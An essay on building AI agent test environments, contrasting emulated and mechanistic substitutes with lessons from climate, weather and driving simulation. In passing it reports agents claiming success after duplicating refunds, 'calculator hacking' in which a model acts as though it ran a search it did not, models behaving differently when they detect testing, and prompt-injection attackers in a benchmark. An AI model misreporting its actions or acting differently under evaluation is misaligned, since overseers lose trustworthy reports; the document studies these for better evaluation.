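# Behavioural emulation and mechanistic modelling in AI evaluation environments: which better predicts failures

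## What a test environment contains and the two ways to build it

Behavioural emulation and mechanistic modelling are two ways to build the artificial environments in which developers test AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. It reads a request and issues a tool call, a structured instruction such as "refund $80 on order 4471". A program outside the model executes the call and returns a result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Agents handle customer accounts, deploy code and send email, so a mistake can cost somebody money. Developers therefore test them before release with substitutes, such as a program that plays the customer and a payment service that moves no money.

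Behavioural emulation uses a script, a recording or a language model to reproduce the outward behaviour of the thing it replaces, without modelling what produces that behaviour. Mechanistic modelling builds the substitute from components with their own state and rules, and computes its behaviour from their interaction. For example, an emulated payment service returns text that looks like a payment service's reply, while a mechanistic one keeps accounts and bases its reply on what is in them. The same agent can look safe in one kind of environment and fail in the other.

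### The parts of a test environment

A test environment has to supply whatever the agent would encounter in real use. The user makes a request and answers questions. Tools execute the agent's calls, or appear to. Stored state is everything that persists between calls, such as orders, balances, files and sent messages. Other agents may share the workspace, as when a shop's agent deals with a supplier's. Some environments add an attacker. In *ToolHazard* (2026), the attacker has the same interfaces and tools as the agent under test and uses prompt injection, planting instructions in data that the agent will later read.

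The environment also needs a grader, the logic that scores the attempt. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two things a grader can examine: the transcript, which is the complete record of an attempt, including every message and tool call, and the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the grader can check the outcome by looking for a reservation in the database.

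Treating the user as part of the environment lets designers keep it the same for every agent they test, so that differences in score reflect the agents and not a change of user. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, does this with a simulated user that has no tools and cannot see the database or the grader's checks. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines the whole apparatus more broadly, with eight components: the tested system, a model of its surroundings, the boundary that contains the experiment, the inputs and disturbances the experimenter can vary, the monitoring, the means of intervening, the preserved records and the remaining risk. The choice between emulation and mechanistic modelling mostly concerns the model of the surroundings.

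Errors in separate parts of an evaluation can compound. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) divides an evaluation into three layers (the tasks, the simulated user and the grader) and multiplies the shares of valid signal that each preserves. If the tasks lose 30% of the signal, the user 20% and the grader 25%, 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and it assumes that the layers fail independently.

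### One choice for each part

A developer chooses between the two designs separately for each part, so most environments are mixed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a customer-service test that has since served as a template for others, and it contains a clean example of each design. Its database is mechanistic. A Python function takes the current state of the database and the agent's call, and returns a new state and a result:

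(s, a) → (s′, o).

The same call on the same database state always returns the same result. A language model plays the customer, following a paragraph of instructions. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and the instructions add, "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." The environment has no variable for debt or sadness. The model reads the conversation so far and writes what such a person might type, which may differ from run to run. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one correct final version and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

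Either part could have been built the other way. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the simulated user some internal mechanism, with a tracker that splits the customer's goal into sub-goals and records them, and a planner that picks the intent of the next turn. Language models run these modules, so the user is still partly an imitation. Stored state can also be imitated, although it seems the most mechanical part. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) replaces the working database with a language model that infers from the transcript what the database would have contained. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) falls between a working database and an inferred one, because a language model writes each tool's reply but must keep it consistent with a stored record of the simulated world.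 Climate modellers mix the two approaches in a similar way when they compute large-scale air flow but use a parameterization, a simplified formula, for clouds too small to compute.

The term "component-built environment" is useful for a test made mainly of running software, stored state and interacting agents, even if a language model plays a customer.

"Emulation" has conflicting uses. Security engineers call a network emulated when virtual machines run real operating systems and exchange real traffic, which is mechanistic modelling by the definitions above. Singh and colleagues point to tools that do this for experiments in which the execution of network protocols matters. Security engineers also use "adversary emulation" to mean replaying the known methods of real attackers, which is behavioural. In climate science, *The Role of Climate Model Emulators in IPCC AR6* defines an emulator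 as a simple model that reproduces the behaviour of a more complex one with less time and computing power. Many climate emulators are statistical stand-ins, though CONSTRAIN's *The role emulator models play in climate change projections* describes some that effectively act as simple climate models. In brain research, the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) reserves "emulation" for recreating the internal architecture and uses "simulation" for matching outward behaviour alone.

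### An $80 refund that costs $160

A customer reports a broken kettle and asks for $80 back. The agent checks the order and calls the refund tool. The call times out, so the agent tries again. The second call succeeds, and the agent tells the customer that the $80 is on its way.

Suppose first that the tool is a script with two canned replies, "timeout" and then "success". In the transcript, the agent appears to recover sensibly from a glitch. The script doesn't model an account, money or what happened to the first request, so nothing in the environment could show otherwise, however many times the test is repeated.

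Now suppose the tool writes to a ledger, and the service processed the first request but its reply was lost. The second request pays out again, so the ledger shows two payments totalling $160. This double payment follows from the tool's rule that each valid request adds a payment and from the state the first request left behind, without anyone having written it into the test.

The example assumes a refund tool without an idempotency key, a label that identifies a retry as the same request so that the service executes it only once. It also assumes one particular history. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, point out that after a timeout a lookup that finds nothing is compatible with three: the request never ran, it is still running, or it finished and the lookup has not caught up. They score each decision by replaying it in all three. Applied to the refund, their scheme gives these totals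 once everything has settled:

| Agent's choice after the timeout | Request never ran | Request still running | Request finished, not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry as a new request | $80 | $160 | $160 |
| Retry with the original key | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Wait or give up | $0 | $80 | $80 |

A tester who relies on the two-line script has in effect assumed the left-hand column.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how real agents behave in such a setting by running nine models through 25,930 episodes in a sandbox of six simulated services. Each episode was graded against a ledger of committed effects. When the service had completed the action but its reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked whether it had gone through before retrying. When the request was still in flight, they duplicated it in 56%. Checking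 did not help in those episodes because the action had not yet taken effect. Across the study, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something, so a grader that relied on their final messages would have missed nearly all of the duplications.

Li proves that careful checking alone cannot remove this failure. Suppose an agent decides only on what it can observe, and always finishes the job within a time T when the first request never ran. In that case, it can finish only by sending the request again. Now suppose the first request does take effect, but after a delay longer than T plus the lag before a lookup shows new entries. Until it retries, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had never run, so it retries here too and the action happens twice. The proof does not apply if the delay has a known limit or if every request carries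 a key.

The ledger still requires the designer to anticipate some faults. Li chose twelve kinds of fault and attached them to particular calls. If no reply had gone missing, the ledger would have shown a single $80 payment. The grader also has to check the right records. Anthropic's guide sketches a refund task whose checks include a refund with the status "processed" and a refund call for no more than $100. Two payments of $80 would satisfy both checks if read literally. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) counts the operations recorded in the target system, because repeated operations can leave the same final value. When responses were lost or delayed, three simpler agent set-ups each repeated the operation in 33 of 50 trials, and the most protected set-up repeated it in none.

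### A correct ledger and a wrong refund

An agent can fail even when the payment tool works perfectly, because the customer may change the request. Suppose a customer asks for $80 for two broken items. While the agent is looking up the order, the customer writes that one of them works after all and that $30 for the other will do. The agent refunds $80. The ledger shows one payment that doesn't exceed the value of the order, and the payment system doesn't flag an error. A test cannot produce this failure if its customer states a complete request once and never changes it, however accurately it models the accounts.

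Current models do much worse when users change their minds in this way. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned tasks that already had reliable graders into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements before arriving at the original task. Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when they received the final request in one message, but only 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most revisions. Length explains little of the loss, since models averaged 0.734 in control conversations with the same number of turns and no revisions, compared with 0.778 for the single message and 0.469 with revisions. The evidence is thinner for agents that act, because most of the tasks end in a static answer, such as code or a database query. In a live setting with tools, tested on one model, withholding a final restatement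 of the request lowered partial credit by 0.103 but did not change the share of fully correct results.

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents web agents with a similar difficulty. Its environment releases each revision when the agent reaches a set stage, for example once it has seen the search results, so fast and slow agents receive it at the same point in the task. Five recent models fully completed between 28% and 43% of the tasks. The revisions do not fully explain those scores, because delivering the requirements midway had mixed effects.

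These users change course because someone thought of that behaviour in advance, just as Li thought of a reply that goes missing. In *AgentChangeBench*, Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated customer a list of goals to pursue in order. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) defines 14 customer behaviours, including stating a wrong date and correcting it a turn later, and opening with an unrelated request before switching to the real one. A language model playing the customer can add variety that nobody planned, but how closely that variety resembles what people do is an empirical question.

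### Three meanings of "predict"

Psychometricians call a test predictively valid if its score forecasts performance in real use. An evaluation can predict failures in at least three ways. It may find a kind of failure that nobody had listed. It may forecast how often a known failure will occur. It may also compare models correctly, by predicting whether a failure will become more or less common with the next model or which of several models will do best.

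*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, separately assesses whether a method can find new failures, predict whether failures will become more or less common, and predict how often they will occur. Its method, deployment simulation, replays recorded conversations up to a chosen turn and has the new model write the next response. Among failures that the paper's comparison method also covered and whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. But it greatly underestimated the frequency of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, while the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Yet a retrospective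 check on GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared, found that the same method would have revealed it before release.

Simulated environments often get relative performance right even when their absolute scores are wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) uses a learned video model to simulate a robot's surroundings. Its results tracked relative performance across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions, with a correlation of 0.86 for the strongest robot policy, but underestimated how often the robot succeeded. In *OccuBench* (2026), language models simulating workplaces sometimes invented a room or left a person off a roster, but capable simulators still mostly agreed on which agent was better. This is plausibly because a shared error lowers every agent's score by a similar amount. But a ranking is of little use to a company releasing a single agent. *SimVerity*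 (2026) therefore has a separate measure for agents that pass in simulation and then fail in deployment, the case that matters most for release. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort any of these predictions if the model behaves differently as a result.

The refund ledger is good for finding out that a double payment can happen, but almost useless for estimating how often one will. Li's 56% applies to episodes in which the experimenter had already arranged for the request to be in flight. If one refund in 10,000 met that condition at a real company, and agents there behaved as they did in the sandbox, the expected rate would be 0.0001 × 0.56, or 5.6 double refunds per 100,000. If one in 100 met it, the rate would be 560 per 100,000. The company would need records of its own traffic to know which rate applies.

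## The same choice in climate and engineering simulation

Climate scientists have long had to decide which processes to calculate from their underlying mechanisms and which to replace with an imitation of their effects. Modellers have represented clouds, the hardest case, both ways, compared the results with observations, and changed the conditions to see which versions still work. AI testing has few experiments of this kind.

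### Clouds smaller than the grid

A climate model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and applies the equations for air flow, heat and moisture to the average conditions in each one. Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, put the usual width of a cell at 50 to 100 km, while a cloud may be only a few hundred metres across. The grid is too coarse to show individual clouds, but they lift heat and water, produce rain and reflect sunlight, so the model needs another way to include their effects.

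Averaging causes the difficulty. Take a cell in which half the air rises at 2 m/s and holds 10 grams of water per kilogram, while the other half sinks at 2 m/s and holds 6. The average vertical speed is 0 and the average humidity is 8. Multiplying these averages gives an upward flow of water of 0 × 8 = 0. The true average flow is

½ × (2 × 10) + ½ × (−2 × 6) = 4.

Water moves upward because the rising air is moister than the sinking air, and the averages contain no trace of that. If w is vertical speed, q is humidity and a prime marks the departure from the cell's average, then

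average(w × q) = average(w) × average(q) + average(w′ × q′).

The grid supplies the first term on the right. A parameterization has to supply the second, and it has to do so from averages that are compatible with many answers:

| Humidity of rising half | Humidity of sinking half | Average speed | Average humidity | True flow of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
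| 6 | 10 | 0 | 8 | −4 |

Modellers call this the closure problem. The equations for the averages contain an unknown they do not determine, so modellers have to add an assumption about how clouds behave.

Engineers meet the same problem when they compute turbulent flow around a wing or through an engine. A Reynolds-averaged model computes only the mean flow and uses a formula for the effect of all the eddies. Large-eddy simulation computes the big eddies and uses a formula only for those smaller than the grid. Direct numerical simulation computes every eddy, down to the size at which friction turns the motion into heat, so it needs no turbulence formula. In the atmosphere that size is about a millimetre (Schneider, Leung and Wills, 2024, *Optimizing climate models with process knowledge, resolution, and artificial intelligence*). A grid that fine would need 10¹⁸ points for one cubic kilometre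 of air.

Every practical simulation of the atmosphere computes motions down to some scale and approximates the smaller ones. Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are General Circulation Models Obsolete?* that turbulence has no natural gap between large and small motions, so any cut-off is arbitrary, and that the available computing power usually determines where it falls. The customer-service test τ-bench also has a cut-off, since it computes the database but uses a language model to simulate the customer.

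### Where to stop computing

The traditional approach is to write a simplified physical model of the missing process. In 1974 Arakawa and Schubert represented the clouds in a grid cell as a set of rising plumes that mix with the air around them, and many climate models still use schemes derived from theirs. The mixing rate strongly affects how much warming a model simulates when greenhouse gases increase, but Schneider and colleagues report that nobody has found a universal formula for it.

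The same approach worked very well for turbulence near the ground. Theorists started from the equations of motion and reduced the problem to a few universal functions, which researchers then measured over a field of wheat stubble in Kansas in 1968. Climate models now use those functions over most of the globe. Convection schemes have worked less well, which Schneider and colleagues attribute to their having grown out of descriptions of what clouds appear to do, without a systematic derivation. A model made of interacting components can therefore still generalise badly if the components are guesses.

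Superparameterization replaces the formula with a small cloud simulation inside every column of the global grid. In the version that Rasp and colleagues used, each embedded simulation had eight columns 4 km wide and ran in 20-second steps, while the global model ran in 30-minute steps. Superparameterization corrected several errors of the conventional scheme, which produced too much drizzle and too few downpours. But the embedded simulation still relies on formulas for droplets and small eddies, and Balaji and colleagues question whether the improvement in simulated climate has justified the extreme amount of computing the method requires.

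Others want to shrink the global grid to a few kilometres, so that models can simulate large storm clouds directly. Schneider and colleagues calculate that a model with a 15 km grid computes 7% of the energy in vertical air motion, while one with a 1.5 km grid computes 43% but needs 1,000 times as much computation. Kilometre-scale simulations show finer detail, such as heavy rain on mountain slopes, but they keep a well-known error of coarse models, too much rain over the tropical South Pacific and Indian Oceans. They also leave out shallow clouds, which strongly affect the Earth's energy balance and need a grid at least ten times finer.

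An option that takes less computation is to train a statistical model to emulate the behaviour of a mechanistic simulation. Rasp and colleagues trained a neural network on one year of output from the superparameterized model, about 140 million examples. The network used the temperature, humidity and wind of a column to predict the heating, moistening and rain that the embedded cloud simulation would have produced. It ran about 20 times faster than the part it replaced. In the global model, under the climate it was trained on, it closely reproduced the average climate and the frequency of heavy rain. It also approximately conserved energy, although nothing in its training required that.

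Schneider and colleagues argue for a hybrid that writes the conservation laws as equations and uses machine learning only for the uncertain functions inside them, such as the mixing rate. One reason is that a climate simulation accumulates errors over some ten million steps without correction, whereas a weather forecast restarts from new observations every day. Even a tiny leak of energy therefore grows into a false trend. The other reason is that a model fitted to recent observations cannot separate the effects of carbon dioxide and temperature on clouds, because the two have risen together. Such a model will give wrong answers about a future in which they no longer rise together, for example if someone cools the planet by dimming sunlight. A model that calculates each process separately can handle that case.

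They don't recommend this everywhere. They say purely data-driven models have done better for river flow and snow depth, because the basic equations are hard to average and the variation already on record plausibly covers future conditions. Whether the record covers future conditions seems a fairly good test of when imitation is safe, and it doesn't depend on how realistic the imitation looks.

Balaji and colleagues argue that conventional climate models are not obsolete, even though they now compete with both more detailed and simpler models. We can observe only one Earth, so researchers have to simulate what different emissions would do. Balaji and colleagues estimate that this takes about 100 simulations of 100 years each. Kilometre-scale models could perhaps manage 10 simulations of 10 years, a hundredth of the simulated years. Simple emulators of the whole climate run millions of times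 faster than a conventional model, but they lack internal physical consistency, which makes it risky to trust them in unfamiliar conditions. Balaji and colleagues would keep models at every level of detail and calibrate each against a more detailed one.

### Tuning and compensating errors

Every parameterization contains numbers that theory and observation only partly determine. Modellers tune these numbers, first for each component and then for the assembled model, until the results match selected observations, such as the balance between incoming sunlight and outgoing heat. Tuning can make a mechanistic model produce correct results even when it misrepresents the underlying processes.

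In an invented example, real clouds cover 60% of a region and reflect half the light that reaches them, so they reflect 30% of the region's sunlight. A model has clouds over only 50% of the region, but they reflect 60% of the light. The total is also 30%, so comparing it with satellite data would show no error. Then warming clears the clouds from a tenth of the region. Real reflection falls to 0.50 × 0.50 = 25%, and the model's falls to 0.40 × 0.60 = 24%. The model overstates the change by a fifth, 6 percentage points instead of 5, because its two errors no longer cancel.

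Large errors could cancel in this way. Schneider and colleagues put typical errors in simulated radiation at around 10 watts per square metre, while doubling carbon dioxide changes the energy balance by about 4. Balaji and colleagues favour a tuning method called history matching, which looks for every parameter setting that the evidence has not ruled out, rather than a single best one. If the evidence rules out every setting, the equations themselves must be wrong. However, they report preliminary results in which compensating errors remain even with this method.

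Assembled models can also surprise their developers. Balaji and colleagues describe a US climate model that, once complete, warmed more in response to carbon dioxide than its developers had expected from working on the parts. Testers hope that a component-built environment will likewise produce behaviour that nobody wrote in. But such a surprise may reflect either the real system or a mistake in the model, and testers can't tell which from the simulation alone.

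Mechanistic models can also miss abrupt failures. The geological record contains evidence of rapid collapses in the Atlantic circulation that carries heat northward. Simplified models reproduce these collapses fairly readily, full climate models less so, and models detailed enough to compute ocean eddies even less. Some climate scientists suspect the full models are too stable. If they are right, adding components has made simulations worse at producing one of the failures that matter most.

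### Learned schemes in a warmer climate

Rasp and colleagues tested their neural network in a changed climate. They warmed the sea surface of a simulated ocean-covered planet by up to 4°C and compared the network with the superparameterized model it imitated. At 4°C, the network's tropical rain belt blurred and unrealistic heating patterns appeared. The network did cope with a new pattern of warm and cool water that exceeded its training temperatures by up to 3°C in places. A second network, trained only on the warm climate, did well at the equator of the cooler planet but failed at the poles, where temperatures were lower than any in its training data. A third network, trained on both climates, worked in both and at the steps in between, which were not in its training data.

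O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, explain why such schemes fail. They trained a random forest, which predicts by averaging similar training examples, to imitate a conventional convection scheme, so they always knew the correct answer. They simulated two climates, with average surface temperatures of 288 K and 295 K (about 15°C and 22°C). In the warmer one, a forest trained on the cooler climate got the change in tropical rainfall badly wrong and had no skill at predicting convective heating within about 25 degrees of the equator. A forest trained only on the warmer climate worked in both.

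The asymmetry arises because the middle latitudes of the warm planet resemble the tropics of the cool one, so the warm training data already contained what the forest needed, whereas nothing on the cool planet resembled the tropics of the warm one. The forest's success depended on whether similar columns of air had occurred anywhere in the training data, whatever latitude or climate they came from.

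The random forest's predictions are averages of physically valid examples, so they conserve energy and never include negative rainfall. This was also true in the warm climate, where the predictions were wrong, so physical plausibility is not enough to show that a simulator is accurate. Researchers have since looked for inputs that keep the same meaning in different climates, and *CERA* (2025) uses a 4°C warming as a stringent test of one such method.

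### A weather model without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction of rare events more directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers created artificial gray swans by deleting strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model that learns to predict the next state of the global atmosphere from the current one.

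The researchers removed every sample with a tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals from one version of the training data, which roughly excluded cyclones of Category 3 to 5. This cut a quarter of the data, so they made a control version by removing the same amount at random but keeping the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

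Models trained on data that included strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it. Models trained without strong storms forecast that pressure would barely fall below 980 hectopascals, when it fell below 970 in the real storms. When a forecast started from an already strong storm, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts showed a moderate storm instead of a devastating one, with no indication that they were unreliable.

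All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even cyclone tracks, so someone choosing between them on a standard benchmark would have had no reason to prefer the ones that could forecast a Category 5 storm.

Models whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin could still forecast some strong storms there, apparently by drawing on storms from other basins. The deep low-pressure systems of the middle latitudes were in all the training data but did not help, because a different mechanism drives them. Physical consistency was a poor guide to which model would fail. None of the FourCastNet versions reproduced the proper balance between wind and pressure near a storm's centre, including those that forecast the storms' intensification well.

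### Hurricanes and record heat

Fitted models now forecast tropical cyclones better than physics-based ones in conditions that their training data cover. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, tested Google DeepMind's cyclone model on storms from 2023 to 2025. For the 2023 and 2024 storms, its average error in position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Its forecasts of wind strength three days ahead were also more accurate than those of a specialised hurricane model, by 3.75 knots on average. The authors equate each gain with roughly a decade of progress in conventional forecasting.

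The model's design fits the findings of Sun and colleagues. Its training data included nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, and the developers retrained it for each test year on all data up to the end of the previous year, so it had already trained on storms similar to the new ones in the test. The model replaces the physics-based calculation of what happens next, but it still starts each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces with the help of a physics-based model.

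The advantage is uneven. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that a related DeepMind model forecast storm locations better than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to underestimate peak winds. Alet and colleagues had dealt with that weakness by training on cyclone records as well as gridded weather data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that an older AI model, Pangu-Weather, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turn suddenly.

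Physics-based forecasts remain useful even where they are less accurate than AI forecasts, because the two make errors in different cases. When Alet and colleagues added their AI model to the weighted average of forecasts that the US National Hurricane Center uses, errors in position fell by 28% on average and errors in wind strength by 6%. At longer lead times, the existing average of conventional models still predicted wind strength better than the AI model alone.

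Results from October 2026 contradict several earlier studies of record-breaking weather, which had suggested that imitation works better for ordinary weather and physics for extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared ensembles of both kinds on heat in 2022 that broke local records from 1979 to 2017. The AI ensembles did better in every region and at every lead time. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were higher than those in every member of the physics-based ensemble, so a forecaster relying on it would have had no warning of them. For the better of the two AI ensembles, the figure was 9% to 17%.

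The earlier studies mostly compared single forecasts, which put the AI models at a disadvantage. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. An AI model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 39°C, so it will never predict the record, however well it has learned the odds. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible day, so it will forecast 42°C about half the time. Grading forecasts only on days when a record was broken adds to the disadvantage, because false alarms go unpenalised and a model that predicted a record every day would score perfectly. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physics-based models typically lead when graders count only events that occurred, and that AI models generally lead when false alarms count more than misses. *Towards Fair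 Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrects the single forecasts statistically before comparing them, and finds the AI models more informative about extremes in most settings.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, extended the test by measuring how far each record was broken. For heat, the AI ensembles' lead grew as the margin increased, partly because the physics-based ensemble forecast too many very large exceedances, while for wind their lead shrank. They also found that changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the rankings of single-forecast models.

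These findings are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues if an event can be unprecedented in one place but not everywhere. A temperature that breaks the July record for one place may be ordinary a few hundred kilometres away or in another month, in which case the training data will contain similar weather. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for the whole globe, and O'Gorman and Dwyer tested their model on a climate whose tropics resembled nothing in the training data. The fitted models failed when the training data had no similar example from anywhere, but often succeeded when the event was new only to its location. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has run the deletion experiment on the newest ensembles.

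### Recorded and reactive traffic

Unlike a weather forecast, the system tested in a driving simulator can affect its surroundings. A developer can record real traffic and replay it around the simulated car, so that every other vehicle follows its recorded path, with all the variety of real human driving. The developer can instead give each vehicle rules for keeping its distance, braking and changing lanes, so that it responds to the tested car. Recorded traffic is the purest form of behavioural emulation. Reactive traffic is closer to mechanistic modelling, although it can also be produced with learned models of drivers.

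Replay is accurate as long as the tested car does roughly what the recorded driver did. Suppose the recorded driver passed a pedestrian at the kerb at a steady 15 m/s, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The new software is more cautious and brakes at 3 m/s², which would stop the car in 5 seconds and 37.5 metres. The car behind follows its recording, continues at 15 m/s and hits the tested car after about 3.7 seconds. An attentive driver who began to brake equally hard one second after the tested car would stop 5 metres short of it, avoiding the crash in the replay.

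Reactive traffic can err in the other direction and hide the tested software's mistakes, because its rules describe drivers who always pay attention. The tested car, travelling at 15 m/s, cuts in 10 metres ahead of a car doing 20 m/s. If the rules make the second car brake at once at 2 m/s², it closes only 6.25 metres of the gap before the speeds match, and the simulator records a successful lane change. A human driver who had glanced away for two seconds would have hit the tested car.

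The two simulators can therefore disagree about the same software in both directions. Software that stops cautiously fails in replay, while software that makes a dangerous lane change passes when the simulated drivers react politely. A developer who ranks two versions by crashes in replay may choose the one that most resembles the recorded driver over the safer one. The further a new version departs from the recorded behaviour, the less informative its replay score is. Reactive traffic removes that limit, but its results depend on the rules for the other drivers, which someone has to check against how people drive.

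### Hypotheses for AI testing

The weather results suggest that recordings and fitted simulators should be best at forecasting how often known failures will occur in familiar use. A company with millions of recorded conversations resembles a weather service with decades of observations. If it is about to give its agent new tools or sell it to a new kind of customer, though, it is closer to a climate modeller, because its records describe conditions that will soon change. Replaying recorded conversations also has the same limit as recorded traffic, since the user's next message was a reply to a different model.

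Emulated users and tools are likely to fail without warning when a test goes beyond the data they were built from, and their average realism is probably a poor guide to when this will happen. A researcher could test this with the method of Sun and colleagues, by fitting a simulated customer to service records from which every dispute that escalated to threats or legal action has been deleted, and checking whether that customer ever escalates. A second version could keep the escalated disputes from one line of business and delete them from another, to test whether the behaviour carries over as strong cyclones did between oceans.

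Compensating errors are a reason to check each part of a component-built environment separately. Suppose requests time out in 2% of simulated refunds and a quarter of the affected customers complain, while in reality 1% time out and half of the affected customers complain. Both give complaints in 0.5% of refunds, so the environment appears to match reality. The company then releases an agent that tells customers about every timeout, and every affected customer complains. The environment predicts complaints in 2% of refunds, but the real rate is 1%. Only a separate check of the timeout rate would have caught the error in advance. Matching one agent's overall failure rate is therefore weak evidence that an environment will predict the next agent's.

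Hybrids look attractive for the reason that Schneider and colleagues give, which is that they use exact rules for what people understand and fitted models for the rest. AI developers have an advantage over climate modellers, who can only approximate a cloud. A developer can often run the same payment software that the company uses, so that part of the environment has no closure problem. Tool simulators that combine a language model with some real components divide the work in the same way.

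The analogy is weakest for people. No known equations govern what a customer will type, and no equivalent of energy conservation rules out impossible behaviour. A simulated user may have components, such as a tracker for its goals and a planner for its next turn, but these resemble the plumes of Arakawa and Schubert more than the equations of motion, because they are reasonable descriptions that nobody has derived from anything more basic. Mechanistic models of users may therefore lack the basis in known laws that is the main reason to trust such models in physics.

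Attackers also make failures harder to predict because they adapt. Someone trying to steal from a refund system will look for whatever its tests left out, whereas a hurricane does not change course when the forecast improves. Even complete records of past attacks can therefore be a poor guide to future ones. Weather forecasters also learn within days whether they were right, thousands of times a year. A developer may wait months after a release to learn the true rate of a rare failure, and may by then be preparing to replace the model.

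Finally, an agent may behave differently because it is being tested. A language model can detect an implausible customer or an empty mailbox and act more cautiously than it would in real use. The atmosphere has no such response, and there is no obvious reason for driving software to brake more carefully in recorded traffic. An environment for testing language models could therefore reproduce every user and tool accurately enough to pass a climate modeller's checks and still give the wrong failure rate.

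## Simulated users and attackers compared with real ones

Developers can check a simulated payment service against the real service's specification, but they can check a simulated customer only by comparing it with real people. Before 2026, hardly anyone had made that comparison for agents that use tools. Most comparisons since then use the customer-service test τ-bench.

### How τ-bench simulates a customer

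Each of τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks includes a paragraph of instructions that only the simulated customer receives, so the agent has to ask what the customer wants. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so, like a real caller, it has to rely on what the agent says it has done.

In the water-bottle task, the customer wants to return the bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order. The instructions tell the customer to choose whichever saves more money and to ask how much each option would save. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The agent passes only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database and mentions both amounts. The database and the required information are each scored 0 or 1 and the two scores are multiplied, so an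 agent that makes the right return but leaves out the $41.64 scores zero.

This kind of grading needs tasks with only one correct final database. If the simulated customer's instructions didn't name a payment method, the customer might choose a different card in each run, and an agent that did everything right could fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguity. As a result, the simulated customers have already made every choice that affects the database, while real customers often haven't.

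Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, a measure of reliability that gives the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeded in c of n recorded attempts, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to pick k successes divided by the number of ways to pick k attempts. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of 15/70, or 21%. The attempts differ only because the two language models word their messages differently each time, so the measure depends on the simulated customer as well as the agent. A simulated customer that behaves almost identically in every run can make an agent look more reliable than it would be with people.

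When Yao and colleagues introduced the test in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, GLM-5.2 completed 81.6% and 89.3%. *J-tau* also compares its results with those of another Japanese version, in which the simulated customer follows different general instructions. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120b beat Kimi K3 by 75.7% to 49.1% in *J-tau* but lost by 62.9% to 69.0% in the other version. Other differences between the two versions may have contributed, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that simulated customers even rank agents correctly.

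### Customers and developers with internal state

*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) made the simulated customer more dependable by giving it a simulated phone with settings such as airplane mode, and 30 tools for reading and changing them. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the customer calls a tool and reports the result instead of making up an answer. The agent can also affect the phone, for example by enabling roaming on the account.

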